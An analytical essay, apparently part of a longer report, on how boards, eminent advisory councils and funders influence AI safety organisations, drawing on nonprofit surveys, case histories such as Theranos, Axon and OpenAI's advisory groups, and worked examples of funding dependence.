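One reason to leave research to researchers is that board members have little time for it. Most are unpaid, and their own work has nearer deadlines. A member who reads the papers on the train to a quarterly meeting cannot know why a team abandoned one method or why an unpromising result is worth another six months. Karnofsky has found that when such members ask questions energetically and make demands, they usually seem to cause chaos. A board that chose the research would also have trouble judging the chief executive, who could fairly reply that the failed project was the board's idea.

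The opposing argument is that a board which never weighs priorities cannot notice the organisation gradually drifting from its mission. Drift usually happens through many small choices rather than a single proposal the board could reject, so a board that compares this year's plan with last year's will find little to worry about. To notice the overall change, members need to have already decided what the organisation should do and what it would give up to do it.

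Manheim leans towards this side, with reservations. He thinks much of a board's value can come from its members' broader strategic views and different knowledge, which an organisation wastes if it asks them only to supervise the chief executive. But he accepts that strategy requires a lot of context and that a demanding board is expensive for a small organisation. He also admits he does not know who is best placed to notice drift.

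The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because nobody can judge a research director without some view of which research matters. Karnofsky gives the example of an invented charity whose mission is to help animals everywhere. One board member may take this to mean helping as many animals as possible, which could lead the charity towards farm animals, while another may want it to keep helping the animals it has always helped. They would reach very different verdicts on the same chief executive. Karnofsky also warns that a nonprofit's head can raise plenty of money while doing a terrible job at the mission. So even his narrow board needs an opinion on priorities. The two sides still disagree about whether the board should form that opinion before the organisation adopts a plan or only when it reviews the person who carried the plan out.

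#### An evaluator that starts selling tools

A hypothetical evaluator has 14 staff and a mission to reduce risks from advanced AI by finding out what AI models can do. In its first year it releases six public reports on dangerous capabilities. In the second year an AI company offers to pay for software that automates some of the tests. Two engineers build it, and then another company asks for its own version. By the end of the fourth year, 15 of the evaluator's 20 staff work on paid tools, and it has published one report that year. Its contracts require it to get customers' permission before publishing any results from the tools.

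In this case the idea came from a customer. The head of engineering made most of the choices by moving people to the new work one at a time, within constraints set by the contracts. The chief executive was accountable to the board for income, which had tripled, but no one was accountable for the five reports a year that the organisation had stopped publishing.

A board that applied Karnofsky's thresholds mechanically would probably miss the change. The workforce grew by 43%, well short of doubling. The evaluator transferred no assets and kept the same mission statement, and the new income made bankruptcy less likely. A board would have a better chance of finding the problem in the contracts. Karnofsky wants boards to examine agreements that require the organisation to get a third party's permission to act, so careful directors might question the publication clause if someone showed it to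 them.

The annual review of the chief executive might also work, depending on what the board measured. She has done very well on income and staff numbers, but her results on how much the public has learned about dangerous AI systems have been getting worse for two years or more. The board can hold that decline against her only if it had decided that informing the public was part of her job and told her so.

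A board that reviewed priorities every year would be more likely to notice the shift early, perhaps when the second customer appeared. It might still make the wrong decision. The tools could be doing more good than the reports did, if the companies run them on every model before release and fix what they find. A director with no technical training might reject the tools out of attachment to the old reports, or approve them because the income is reassuring.

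Still, much of what changed is easy to understand without technical training. Anyone could read the evaluator's findings in the first year, but by the fourth year mostly only its customers could. Who paid for the work and how many staff were assigned to it had also changed. Directors can ask about all of this in 15 minutes, but they might need weeks of study to choose between two methods of testing a model for deception. It makes sense for them to leave the methods to the researchers and ask whom the research is for.

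The case for having the board weigh priorities is therefore stronger for an evaluator whose findings other people rely on, as long as the board confines itself to large choices of this kind. Karnofsky's advice better suits a new nonprofit with three employees, where, as he points out, the worst result of an inattentive board may be that a modest budget is badly spent. The invented evaluator has also moved between Manheim's categories. It began as a research organisation, which the founder could reasonably lead, and became largely a provider of services, which Manheim says needs a stronger board. He leaves open what signal should prompt such a change, but the first contract that restricts publication would be a sensible one.

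### Survey evidence on nonprofit boards

Either approach depends on directors who know something about the organisation's work and regularly assess its head. Many nonprofit boards do not do this. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *6 steps board members should take when evaluating a ceo* (2017), 60% of American nonprofit executives told a 2017 study by BoardSource, which researches and supports nonprofit boards, that they had been evaluated in the past year, and 15% said they had never had a formal assessment. The study is most likely BoardSource's *Leading with Intent* (2017). For what appears to be the same edition, BoardSource received answers from 1,378 chief executives and 381 board chairs, including both the chief executive and the chair at 191 organisations.

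About two in five chief executives had gone a year without the review that Karnofsky considers a board's main job. Oversight may be weaker still, because an executive can count a friendly chat with the chair as an evaluation, and even a thorough evaluation may not cover research or programmes. The Chronicle of Philanthropy suggests that some volunteers lack the time or experience to evaluate an executive, and that others fear criticism will drive the person away. John Russell, who chaired the board of a health nonprofit in New York, told the Chronicle that founders are especially hard to assess because they have basically created the board for themselves. This problem is probably common in AI safety, a young field in which founders often still run their organisations.

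The evidence on how boards use their time is less precise. Nonprofit Law Blog's *2026 Leading with Intent Survey* (2026) summarises the results that BoardSource published in 2024, but gives no hours or percentages. Boards spent too little time learning about their organisations' programmes and understanding their own role, although they considered the latter very important. Boards that understood their role better spent more time on strategy and the future, but discussing strategy may itself have improved their understanding.

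Boards nevertheless rated themselves strongest in oversight and in looking after the mission. This is hard to reconcile with their limited knowledge of the programmes through which a nonprofit carries out its mission. A director can feel confident that the organisation is keeping to its mission because they have read nothing to the contrary in the board papers.

Board chairs' opinions of their boards deserve particular caution. Leading Edge, which surveys Jewish nonprofits, found that 95% of chairs thought board meetings were a productive use of time, but only 68% of chief executives agreed. Of the chairs, 81% rated the board's overall effectiveness favourably, compared with 64% of chief executives. eJewishPhilanthropy's *Leading Edge survey of Jewish nonprofit board members finds wide gaps* reports that ordinary members generally fell in between. A survey of chairs alone would therefore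 give a flattering picture, although chief executives' answers are not neutral either, since they have their own reasons to find meetings tiresome.

Many boards are also unprepared to replace the chief executive they are supposed to judge, as OpenAI's was in 2023. The *2015 Survey on Board of Directors of Nonprofit Organizations* found that 69% had no succession plan for their current executive director and 42% had no audit committee. Leading Edge found that only 8% of the Jewish nonprofits it surveyed had a succession plan for their chief executive, compared with roughly a third of other nonprofits.

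Newer figures on board time may come from BoardSource's 2026 survey. Chief executives and board chairs answered it between June and August 2026, and the questions covered how boards divide their time, according to BoardSource's *Survey collection*. According to BoardSource's *What is Leading with Intent?*, the first brief covers board size, terms, committees, meetings and recruitment, and more briefs will follow. The respondents volunteered to fill in a long questionnaire about governance in return for a governance toolkit, so they are probably more interested in the subject than most and may not represent American charities as a whole.

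The sampled charities also differ greatly from AI safety organisations. BoardSource's *Overview of LWI Participants* covers 468 American public charities, 40% of them with an annual income below $1 million. Human services charities are the largest group, at 37%, and 70% of the charities that described their service model provide services directly. On Manheim's account, boards should be more active in such charities than in research nonprofits. If even these boards find too little time for programmes, the boards of research nonprofits may well spend less, but the survey cannot show whether they do.

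None of these surveys gives separate figures for AI safety organisations, and it is unclear whether anyone has run a comparable survey of their boards. The field is small enough for a researcher to ask most of these organisations when the board last reviewed the chief executive, how many hours it spent last year choosing between research directions, and whether it changed any of those directions. Manheim has in effect answered the last two questions for a single board meeting.

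## Judging prestigious boards and advisory councils by what they changed

Most small nonprofits publish nothing about what their boards have changed. Boards and councils of famous people leave a fuller record, because journalists cover them and members sometimes write about the experience. That record can be used to test a common argument for recruiting such people. The argument is that a Nobel laureate or former minister has spent decades earning a good reputation and will not let an organisation misuse it, so they will object to bad decisions and resign publicly if the leaders do not listen.

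The argument depends on eminent members knowing what is happening, having time to work out what it means, and being able to harm the organisation by resigning. Two of the best-known cases against it come from outside AI.

### The tobacco industry's scientists and the directors of Theranos

In January 1954 American cigarette companies answered research linking smoking with lung cancer by publishing "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They promised to pay for research into the question and to appoint an advisory board of distinguished scientists with no stake in cigarettes. The Scientific Advisory Board reviewed applications to the industry's research body, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, and recommended which to fund.

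But from the 1960s the companies' lawyers chose some of the research themselves, as "special projects" that the council administered without sending them to the Scientific Advisory Board. The lawyers favoured work that might help the companies in court or before Congress. The board's members could reject weak applications sent to them, but they had no say over the special projects. Someone who checked only the grants they approved might well have been reassured. Meanwhile the companies cited the council's research as proof of their good faith, and for decades they denied that anyone had shown smoking to cause cancer. The council closed after the companies' 1998 settlement with the American states.

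The directors of Theranos had legal authority that the tobacco scientists lacked. Theranos was a Californian company that claimed it could run many medical tests on a few drops of blood. By 2014 its board included Henry Kissinger and George Shultz, both former secretaries of state, William Perry, a former secretary of defence, and James Mattis, a retired general. Few of the directors knew much about laboratory testing. Elizabeth Holmes, the founder, held shares that gave her more than 99% of the votes, so she could replace any director who opposed her. The journalist John Carreyrou reported in *Bad Blood* (2018) that the board could not reach a quorum without her.

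Carreyrou describes two earlier occasions when directors challenged Holmes. In 2007 Avie Tevanian, a former Apple executive, asked why the company kept missing its targets, and left the board under pressure. In 2008 the directors decided to replace Holmes as chief executive after hearing about doubtful revenue forecasts, but she talked them out of it in one meeting. The board therefore came closest to acting when its members were less famous and Holmes did not yet have an overwhelming majority of the votes.

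In 2014 Tyler Shultz, who worked at Theranos, warned his grandfather George, one of its famous directors, that the company's tests were unreliable. George Shultz believed Holmes instead. He had vouched for her, so believing his grandson would have meant admitting a large mistake. Carreyrou exposed the company in *The Wall Street Journal* in 2015, and Theranos soon moved several of the eminent directors to a separate "board of counselors". The company dissolved in 2018, and a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors in 2022.

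### Google's council and Axon's ethics board

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. Its eight members included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and William Burns, a former deputy secretary of state. According to Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019), the council would consider hard questions under the company's AI principles, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. Google planned four meetings, starting in April, and a public report summarising the discussions.

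Kent Walker, Google's chief legal officer, said the council would review projects and plans but could not veto them, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an “AI council” to head off controversy* (2019). He said the council's reports "will help keep us honest". Critics focused more on its members. Some AI experts objected to Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company, and to Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

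Time reported that within a week one person had declined the invitation and hundreds of Google employees had signed a petition to remove James over her positions on gay and transgender people. Google ended the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and apparently before its first meeting, so the members had no chance to affect any project. The employees had more influence than the advisers. They had also influenced Google before. It wrote its AI principles after a staff rebellion made it retreat from a military contract.

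The ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, lasted about three years and had some influence. In 2019 it advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to do so at the time. In 2022 a majority of the board voted against a limited police trial of Taser-carrying drones. Shortly afterwards, Axon announced a much more ambitious plan to develop such drones for use in schools in response to mass shootings.

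Axon had not consulted its ethics board about its plan for school drones. According to *How to design an AI ethics board*, by Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, nine of the eleven members resigned, and Axon paused the plan at about the same time. Public outcry was already loud by then, so the pause cannot be credited to the members alone. Later that year Axon formed an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which gives feedback on a limited number of products from a racial equity standpoint. The resignations may have helped stop one product, at least for a while, but they also left Axon free to choose new advisers and give them a narrower role.

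Axon's board is still the better model of the two, because its members had at least once given unwelcome advice that the company took. But the company had not bound itself to consult them on the next difficult decision.

### OpenAI's council on well-being

On 14 October 2025 OpenAI announced a council of specialists in psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction. They were to advise the company, ask questions and help define healthy interactions with AI, according to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025). OpenAI promised them regular check-ins and recurring meetings, but not a vote or veto, and wrote that "we remain responsible for the decisions we make."

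Hours after the announcement, Altman wrote on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults, a feature that became known as "adult mode". He had not warned his employees. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which relays *The Wall Street Journal*'s reporting, says the council unanimously opposed the plan when OpenAI briefed it in January 2026. Members thought erotic conversations could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find a way to access them. One member, thinking of users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to the chatbot, warned of a "sexy suicide coach".

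OpenAI had already told the members it meant to go ahead despite their concerns, and work on the feature continued, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. At one stage the company's age-prediction system mistook about 12% of minors for adults, which could have given millions of OpenAI's roughly 100 million weekly under-age users access to the feature. OpenAI replied that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system is foolproof.

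In early March OpenAI postponed the launch of adult mode, saying it had more important work to do. Later that month it shelved the feature indefinitely, and in September there was still no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). OpenAI therefore did what the council had advised, at least for now.

Whether it did so because of the council is less clear. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), drawing on the *Financial Times*, lists several other pressures:

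- Engineers could not reliably stop models trained on sexual material from producing illegal scenarios.
- Some employees doubted that the feature fitted OpenAI's mission.
- Some investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside".

The Next Web suggests that the investors may have been decisive. The timing supports this, because the council's unanimous opposition in January did not change the plan, but the combined pressure in March did.

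Some evidence does suggest that the advisers influenced the halt. OpenAI said it would conduct long-term research on the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before making a decision, and emotional dependence was one of the two dangers the advisers had raised. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* also mentions the council's opposition in its account of the halt. Perhaps the advisers gave employees and investors an argument they could use. If so, the leak to *The Wall Street Journal* probably helped, since private advice could not have reached most investors.

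The council's influence is easier to see on smaller questions. OpenAI had consulted several of the experts individually before it formed the council, and says they helped it decide which parental controls to build first and how to word alerts to parents. *An update on our mental health-related work* (OpenAI, February 2026) says the company was working closely with council members on a "trusted contact" feature for adult users. These are OpenAI's own accounts, but they are plausible, because the advisers were helping to improve things the company already wanted to build, which is much easier than persuading it to drop something.

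The membership has also shrunk. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* names eight members at the launch, but by June 2026 OpenAI's page listed only six. Sara Johansen of Stanford and Andrew Przybylski of Oxford were missing, and the page gave no reason. They may have resigned over adult mode or been too busy, but an outsider can't tell.

### The mathematicians who published their advice

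A second group of OpenAI advisers left a much clearer record. In September 2026 the company said an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, and more than 100 other long-standing problems. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* announced that the company would take outside advice on how to review and communicate such results.

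OpenAI first approached several mathematicians about an external advisory board. With OpenAI's agreement, they instead formed an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), and invited others to join. Its nine members include the Fields medallists Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. AGMAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* explains that members take no payment, publish their recommendations and have no power over any company's decisions. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton provides technical support.

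The group asked mathematicians for their views, received more than 600 replies and issued recommendations on 29 September. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) first asks AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models, then sets out how they should release the results, since the group expects the testing to continue. A week later OpenAI released 722 manuscripts and said that AGMAI's recommendations had informed the release. The table compares some of the requests with The Indian Express' account of the release in *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*.

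| What AGMAI asked companies to do | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Said it would continue |
| Deposit results in scholarly repositories that no AI company controls | Used a GitHub repository, with protocols for revising and citing papers |
| Give the prompts, summarised reasoning, time and estimated cost for each result | Gave an average amount of computing, and summaries of the model's approach to ten selected problems |
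| Turn proofs into computer-checkable form as far as possible | Did so for many, and promised more |
| Explain how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Said that it had given the model about 4,000 problems |

The full release may meet more of the requests than appear in the newspaper's summary, but OpenAI seems to have done most to meet the requests about presentation and to have rejected the one that would have limited its research. The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* reports that the Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, accused OpenAI of overlooking AGMAI's central premise. That is a little unfair, because AGMAI wrote most of its recommendations for companies that would not stop. But the association could make the criticism only because AGMAI had published its advice. Nobody can compare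 the well-being council's advice with what the company did without relying on leaks.

AGMAI may also influence only the releases on which OpenAI chooses to follow its advice. The group had asked companies to release significant results as soon as possible. On 26 October OpenAI claimed to have proved part of another famous problem in physics, concerning Yang–Mills theory, but did not release the 1,147-page proof. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a "shepherding committee" of five physicists is deciding what to do with the proof and wants to be convinced that it is correct. If so, the committee has a more direct say over this proof than AGMAI has over any of OpenAI's decisions, though it is unclear whether OpenAI could overrule the committee.

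### DeepMind's committees and Meta's Oversight Board

DeepMind's ethics board is known mainly for its secrecy. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, newspapers reported that DeepMind's founders had insisted on the board, but neither company published a list of its members, so outsiders cannot judge whether it ever changed anything. DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee, which oversees the company's human rights policy, is easier to assess. Schuett and colleagues say it played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins.

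Meta's Oversight Board can make binding decisions, which none of the other bodies could do except the directors of Theranos. Its decisions cover content on Facebook and Instagram, so if it finds that Meta wrongly removed a post, the company has to restore it. In 2021 the Board reviewed Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol. It upheld the suspension but found that the company's rules did not provide for an indefinite one, and gave the company six months to reconsider. Facebook then set a term of two years.

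The board has authority only over individual cases. Its members also recommend changes to Meta's policies, but the company only has to reply to these. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would substantially loosen its rules on hate speech and end its American fact-checking programme. The board's members later criticised the company for making the changes hastily and outside its regular procedure, but they could not reverse them. An AI company could likewise let outsiders decide whether one model is safe to release while keeping control of what it builds next.

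Within its limits, the Oversight Board is much easier to judge than an advisory council, because each case has a question, a published decision and an action that Meta either took or did not take. OpenAI's well-being advisers were considering a far more important question than what should happen to one post, but nobody can say with confidence that their advice determined the outcome.

### Research institutes with famous advisers

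The important question about an AI safety organisation's eminent advisers is whether they affect its research. Two well-known institutes have both listed Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk among their advisers. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that funds research and campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, has also listed the actors Alan Alda and Morgan Freeman. The other, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, studies threats that could cause human extinction or the collapse of civilisation.

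There seems to be no public record of either group of advisers stopping, starting or redirecting a research project through their advice. They may have done so in private conversations that nobody recorded, but an outsider has no grounds for treating either group as a check on research.

Musk affected research at the Future of Life Institute by funding it, which he could have done without being an adviser. He gave the institute $10 million in 2015, and it used part of the money, along with a grant from Open Philanthropy, to support 37 research projects. At Cambridge, as at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the university is responsible for staff and grants, so even if the advisers persuaded a director, the director might need the university's consent to act.

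Some advisers on these lists know the field well. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who has advised both institutes, could judge a research proposal on AI safety far better than most directors. Alda and Freeman lack that expertise, but they can bring the subject to people who would never read a technical paper. An institute can reasonably want both kinds of help, but it would be clearer if it listed celebrities as supporters and reserved "adviser" for people it regularly consults.

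The institutes could settle most of the doubt by publishing a short yearly note on when the advisers met, which projects they saw and what changed afterwards. Schuett and colleagues suggest that an ethics board at an AI company might try to influence the company's research agenda, for instance by arguing for more safety work. Advisers to a safety institute could do the same, probably with a more sympathetic audience, but they would need to see the agenda before the institute hired people to carry it out.

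### What eminent members know and how much time they have

The argument from reputation first assumes that members hear about plans early enough to protect their reputations. In most of these cases that assumption was weak. Axon's members did not learn of the school drones in time to advise on them. The tobacco scientists did not review the lawyers' projects. OpenAI briefed its well-being council before adult mode was ready, but only after Altman had publicly announced the feature.

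Fame can sometimes help with this, because employees who do not trust their managers may confide in a respected outsider. Schuett and colleagues suggest that an ethics board could serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. Tyler Shultz confided in his grandfather, who then had the information that the argument from reputation requires. It did not help, because his grandfather trusted the founder more.

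The evidence on directors' time comes mostly from large companies. Fich and Shivdasani (2006), in *Are Busy Boards Effective Monitors?*, called a board busy if most of its outside directors held three or more directorships. Companies with busy boards were less profitable, had lower market values relative to their assets, and were less likely to replace the chief executive after poor results. But Ferris, Jagannathan and Pritchard (2003), in *Too Busy to Mind the Business?*, found no sign that directors with several seats avoided committee work, or that their companies were more likely to face lawsuits for securities fraud.

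These findings are compatible, because a director can attend committees and avoid lawsuits without pressing a failing chief executive very hard. Struggling companies may also attract different kinds of directors, so the first study does not prove that busyness caused the poor results.

A third study, *Independent Director Incentives* (Masulis and Mobbs, 2014), is more useful for judging a small institute. It found that directors with several seats give more effort to the more prestigious companies. When one of a director's companies rose in prestige relative to the others for reasons outside the director's control, the director attended more of its meetings. Concern for reputation therefore makes directors work harder, but mainly at the companies that can add most to their reputation. A former minister who sits on a bank's board and advises an AI safety organisation with 15 employees probably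 gives the small organisation less effort. A less famous member, for whom it is the most important appointment, may read the papers more carefully.

Scrutinising research properly can take a lot of work. If AGMAI's nine members divided OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts among themselves and each read one a day, they would need about 80 days. Nobody asked them to, and they sensibly advised on how to release the results instead. Advisers to a research institute face the same problem on a smaller scale. They can often judge whether a project is worth doing, but they have little chance of noticing that an experiment has gone wrong.

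### What speaking up and resigning cost

Reputation matters to directors after a public failure. Srinivasan (2005), in *Consequences of Financial Reporting Failure for Outside Directors*, studied companies that had to correct their accounts. Where the company had overstated its earnings, 48% of outside directors left within three years, compared with 33% at similar companies with similar performance. Outside directors of the overstating companies also left 25% of their positions on other boards.

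Those penalties followed errors that the companies had to announce. An unwise research agenda seldom leads to such an announcement. If an institute spends five years on a method that turns out not to matter, its advisers are unlikely to lose other appointments, and most people will never connect them with the decision. Fear of scandal may therefore make eminent members careful about money and personal conduct but have little effect on the choice of research.

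Concern for their reputations can also encourage people to leave quietly. *Do Independent Director Departures Predict Future Bad Events?* (Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz, 2017) found that after independent directors left unexpectedly, companies did worse and were more likely to correct their accounts or face a fraud lawsuit. Some of those directors may have seen trouble coming and left to protect their reputations, which did little to help investors who did not know why they had left.

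Resignations put more pressure on an organisation if many members leave together, give their reasons and do so while the leaders can still change course. The Axon resignations came close to this, and the company paused its plan. They also worked partly because Axon sells to police departments, which depend on public consent. At Google, by contrast, one person's refusal to serve and a staff petition ended the council without changing any project it might have reviewed. An organisation can also replace advisers much more easily than staff, and no company depends on its advisory council as OpenAI depended on its employees in 2023.

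An AI safety organisation may be more vulnerable to resignations than a large company, because it has few funders, and governments and AI companies listen to it because they think its work is honest. Suppose three respected scientists left its council and wrote that the director had suppressed an unwelcome result. The main funder would almost certainly ask questions before renewing the grant. If they left because they thought the organisation was working on the wrong problem, the funder might well see this as an ordinary disagreement among experts. Resignations therefore protect better against dishonesty than against poor research priorities.

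A member can also resign only once. After that, they no longer hear about the next decision, and the leaders may choose a more agreeable successor. Hairer, one of the AGMAI mathematicians, relies instead on members being able to criticise OpenAI publicly while remaining in the group. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (Hairer, 2026), he accepts that AI companies can ignore the group or use it for publicity, but writes that the members have signed nothing limiting their public statements apart from the usual confidentiality requirements. He also argues that by refusing to talk, mathematicians would have let OpenAI portray them as out of touch.

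Jerome Buzzi, a fellow mathematician, replied under the post that the companies could easily have hired academics to help them meet scholarly standards if they had wanted to. OpenAI's mixed response to the recommendations partly supports both men. The group did not stop the testing, but it published its advice, so anyone could check whether OpenAI had followed it. Advisers to a research institute could ask for the same freedom to publish before they agree to be named on its website.

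## Measuring how much a funder controls

An executive director can usually ignore an adviser, but it is much harder to ignore a funder who pays half the staff. A funder has no vote, but its funding decisions can force an organisation to close, and it can influence the research in milder ways long before that. It is easy to calculate how long an organisation could last without a funder's money, but harder to find out what the funder asked for and whether anyone felt able to refuse.

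### The means of control and the traces they leave

| Means of control | Effect on the research | Written trace |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing whom to fund | Decides which organisations and questions get started | Lists of grants, but seldom of refusals |
| Call for proposals | Names the topics before anyone applies | The call itself, usually public |
| Restricted grant | Ties the money to one purpose | The grant agreement and the annual accounts |
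| Milestones | Make payments depend on results by set dates | The agreement and progress reports, usually private |
| Renewal | Makes staff plan around the funder's next decision | Sometimes only an email or a phone call |
| Board or observer seat | Gives the funder's nominee a vote, or a place at meetings without one | Public filings for directors, but generally not for observers |

Choosing whom to fund is probably the most powerful of these, because a rejected proposal may never become a project. A funder that turns down ten applications on the same neglected question will rarely disclose it, and applicants who hope to apply again have good reason to keep quiet.

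Calls for proposals are much more open. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund research on making AI systems follow human intentions and remain under human control. The programme began with over £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists. AISI later announced the first 60 grants and more funding, bringing the total to £27 million. Applicants design their own experiments, but a researcher whose question falls outside the call has to change the question or seek funding elsewhere.

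Two 2025 grants recommended by Open Philanthropy show the difference between restricted and unrestricted money. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI* lists $28,675,000 over three years for FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, to expand its technical team, start an internship and fellowship programme and support a governance team. Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* lists $11,510,081 over two years for that think tank as general support, which it can normally spend as it sees fit. The record of FAR.AI's grant is more specific about what the money is for, but an outsider still cannot tell whether the funder wanted a governance team or FAR.AI had already planned one and asked for the money.

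Milestones can influence research even when the funder and the researchers agree on the question. If a team must deliver a working lie detector for AI models by month six, it has a reason to deliver a poor one on time instead of reporting in month four that the method cannot work. An outsider would see only that the team met its milestone.

The need to renew a grant may affect research even when the funder asks for nothing. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, the commentator Zvi (2025) argues that people who must periodically justify their existence start to plan their work around the next application and avoid projects that are hard to explain. He calls this effect "severe warping". Zvi's own position is unusual because anonymous donors support his writing almost unconditionally, but he has experience of both receiving funding and helping to choose grants.

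### What happens when the largest funder leaves

A hypothetical evaluator spends $6.0 million a year, or $0.5 million a month. One funder gives it $3.6 million a year, a second gives $1.2 million, and eight other donors give $150,000 each. The evaluator holds $2.0 million in reserve.

If the first funder left, the evaluator would still receive $0.2 million a month, so it would be short by $0.3 million a month. Dividing the reserve by that gap shows that it would last 6.7 months. If the second funder left instead, the gap would be $0.1 million a month and the reserve would last 20 months. If one of the small donors left, the reserve would last 13 years.

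The reserve may run out sooner than 6.7 months. The small donors may have relied on the first funder's judgement, and if they all leave too, the gap rises to $0.4 million a month and the reserve lasts five months. A careful board would also set aside money for redundancy pay and for handing over unfinished work. If that came to $0.8 million, the remaining $1.2 million would cover the original gap for four months.

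Suppose the first funder asks the evaluator to drop a study of whether AI models conceal their aims and have the staff test the models' hacking skill instead. The directors think this is a mistake and estimate they would need nine months to find $3.6 million a year elsewhere. Their freedom to refuse depends heavily on how soon the payments could stop.

| If the directors refuse and the funder leaves | No notice | Twelve months' notice |
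|---|---|---|
| Time until the reserve runs out, if nothing else changes | 6.7 months | 18.7 months |
| Reserve after a nine-month search for new money | None, and $0.7 million short | $2.0 million |
| Immediate cut in spending needed to complete the search | About 16% | None |

Without notice, the directors would have to cut spending by about a sixth at once, probably by dismissing people, before they knew whether anyone would replace the money. With twelve months' notice, they could finish the search while the first funder was still paying. Even if they replaced only half of its money, they would be short $0.15 million a month after it left, and the reserve would cover that for another 13 months. They would then have more than two years from the date of the refusal to raise the rest or shrink gradually.

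The directors might still agree to the request because they value the funder's opinion, but they would not be agreeing just to make payroll. Notice has this effect only if the grant agreement makes it binding, even when the two sides disagree about research. An informal assurance gives less protection, since the funder is most likely to disregard it when annoyed with the organisation.

A grant for several years gives similar protection, but the protection shrinks as the grant nears its end. Six months into a three-year grant, a board that refuses a funder's request can count on 30 more months of money, but after 33 months it can count on only three. The same directors might refuse a request in the first year and accept an identical one in the third. To judge how free a board was when it made a particular decision, a reader needs to know when its main grant was due to end.

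### How concentrated the money is

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is by most accounts the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work. It gave about $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, according to *AI safety funder bulletin*, which compares the field's funders. Coefficient Giving lists individual grants on its website, but the bulletin has no total for the AI safety grants it leaves unpublished, so outsiders cannot calculate its exact share of AI safety funding.

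The published grants are still large enough to show that the biggest funder gives far more than the others. Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). Including its 2025 grants to FAR.AI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Coefficient has committed about $76 million to three organisations. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, directed a little over $60 million in all of 2025, according to the bulletin. The comparison is rough because Coefficient is paying its grants over several years, but Longview is itself one of the larger sources of money.

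Most of the remaining funders are much smaller. The bulletin describes one fund that makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals, independent researchers and new projects. The fund would have to make 143 grants of $200,000 to match the one to FAR.AI. A small fund can support an unfashionable idea by paying one researcher for a year, but few funders could pay for a team of ten if the researcher then wanted to hire one.

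A large grant does not by itself prove that an organisation depends on the funder. The grant to FAR.AI averages $9.6 million a year and the grant to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy $5.8 million, but these sums have to be compared with each organisation's spending. American nonprofits report their spending and reserves on Form 990, though the form may not show how much of the reserves they are free to use, since money from a restricted grant can pay only for the work the grant covers.

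Open Philanthropy wrote in *OpenAI general support* (2017) that it was often hesitant to provide too high a proportion of an organisation's funding. It was comfortable with its share of OpenAI's funding, because OpenAI had other large sources, but less comfortable about its other grantees working on AI risk. It therefore had most reason to worry about dominating the smaller organisations that needed its money most.

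New donors could reduce this concentration, although much of the expected money comes from people whose wealth depends on AI companies.

### What health research has found about sponsors

Most of the systematic evidence on how funders affect research agendas comes from health, where companies and governments have paid for a great deal of research and left plenty of records. Fabbri, Lai, Grundy and colleagues (2018), in *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda*, reviewed 36 studies:

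- Nineteen compared the topics of research with different sponsors. They found that companies favoured questions about products, processes or activities that someone could sell.
- Seven used internal industry documents, which showed companies choosing topics that supported their legal and policy positions. The tobacco lawyers' "special projects" are an example of this.
- Ten used surveys or interviews. The researchers were generally aware that sponsorship could influence their priorities.

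The comparisons of topics don't show whether funders changed what scientists studied. If a drug company pays mostly for drug trials, it may have drawn scientists away from studying diet or exercise, or it may have found scientists who already wanted to test drugs. The internal documents are better evidence of intention, but they come from industries that courts forced to open their files, and those industries probably behaved worse than most.

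For philanthropists and governments, public funding is a better comparison. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used data from the US National Institutes of Health to study how scientists respond to calls for research on particular topics. It took substantial expected funding to persuade scientists to work on even slightly different topics, so such calls may mostly attract people already close to the subject.

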